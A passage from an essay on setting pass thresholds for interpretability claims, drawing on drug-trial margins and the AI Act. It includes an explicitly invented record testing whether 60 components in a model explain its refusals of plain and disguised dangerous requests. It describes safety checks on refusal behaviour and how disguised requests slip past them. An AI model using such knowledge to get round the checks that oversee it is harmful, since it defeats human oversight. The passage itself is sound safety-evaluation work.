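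Nobody should loosen a limit because it is hard to reach. EMA's draft rule against choosing margins because they are achievable suits interpretability better than FDA's more lenient approach, since researchers who need more data can usually run more prompts. Similarly, the amended AI Act lets smaller companies run a simpler quality-management system but still requires "the degree of rigour" needed to comply. To prevent biocreep, companies should also compare every version of a circuit with the full model.

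A very strict threshold could do harm if it stopped people from using an imperfect explanation when they had nothing better. An alarm that catches half of all failures may be worth having if the alternative is no alarm. Preventing harm can therefore justify a lower threshold, but not if the explanation would replace a manual check that already catches more failures.

Sometimes the evidence can't support any defensible threshold, and the researcher should then say so. The FDA did this when it concluded that past trials of aspirin couldn't support a margin for deaths after a heart attack. For a circuit, the equivalent problem might be that wrong explanations score as well as the proposed one, or that there are too few examples of the relevant attack. Companies have little incentive to publish such results. A standard can make these results harder to hide by requiring companies to agree on the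 wording for every outcome before the test and give a dated copy to an outside reviewer.

### A record for a refusal claim

A short record can hold everything a reviewer needs. *Verdicts* recommends that researchers report each verdict with its strongest and weakest evidence, main gap and scope. The record below adds the reasons for the cutoffs and the decision that depends on them. The company, model and results in it are invented.

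| Entry | Details |
|---|---|
| Claim | In model R, these 60 components are enough to make the model refuse dangerous requests. |
| Use | Staff will skip the manual check of refusals after any update that leaves the 60 components unchanged. |
| Risk | High. Nobody else would check those updates, and a missed failure could help someone cause serious harm. |
| Test | All other components take their values from a matching harmless request. The metric is the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes". Recovery is the average restored effect divided by the average gap. |
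| Limit for "better than nothing" | Recovery of at least 70%. |
| Reason | Only 1% of wrong explanations scored above 68%. They were the best circuits from equally long searches on unrelated tasks, and copies of the real circuit with a fifth of the components replaced. The company accepts a 1% rate because a false pass would cost far more than a false rejection. |
| Limit for this use | The 60 components must favour refusing on at least 99.9% of the dangerous requests that the full model refuses. Plain and disguised requests must each meet the limit. |
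| Reason | Before seeing any scores, a safety panel judged that losing two refusals per 1,000 would be serious. The limit allows half that. |
| Main assumption | Changes to other components won't stop the model refusing. An update that left the 60 components unchanged but reduced refusals would disprove this. |
| Fixed in advance | All the entries above and the wording for each possible verdict. An outside reviewer holds a dated copy. |
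| Recovery | 84% (95% interval 81% to 87%). Passes. |
| Plain requests | No failures in 4,000, so the lower limit is 99.91%. Passes. |
| Disguised requests | Nine failures in 4,000, so the lower limit is 99.57%. Fails. |
| Past updates | None of 25 relevant updates reduced refusals. The true share that would do so could still be as high as 14%. |
| Verdict | The 60 components push model R towards refusing. The evidence doesn't show that they are enough for disguised requests. |
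| Decision | The manual check continues. Staff may use the circuit to choose which requests to check first. |
| Main gap | The mechanism for refusing disguised requests. |

If the standard had required only 70% recovery, this circuit would have passed and the company would have dropped its manual check. The nine failures amount to 2.25 per 1,000, above the rate the panel considered serious.

If the company finds a better circuit, it will need 3,688 new disguised requests to show a success rate of 99.9% with no failures, or about 5,600 if it wants to allow one failure. It should choose between those plans before testing. The assumption about updates is harder to check, because bringing the 14% down to 1% would take 367 updates without a contradiction. The company would probably have to create its own test updates, including some designed to weaken refusals without touching the 60 components.
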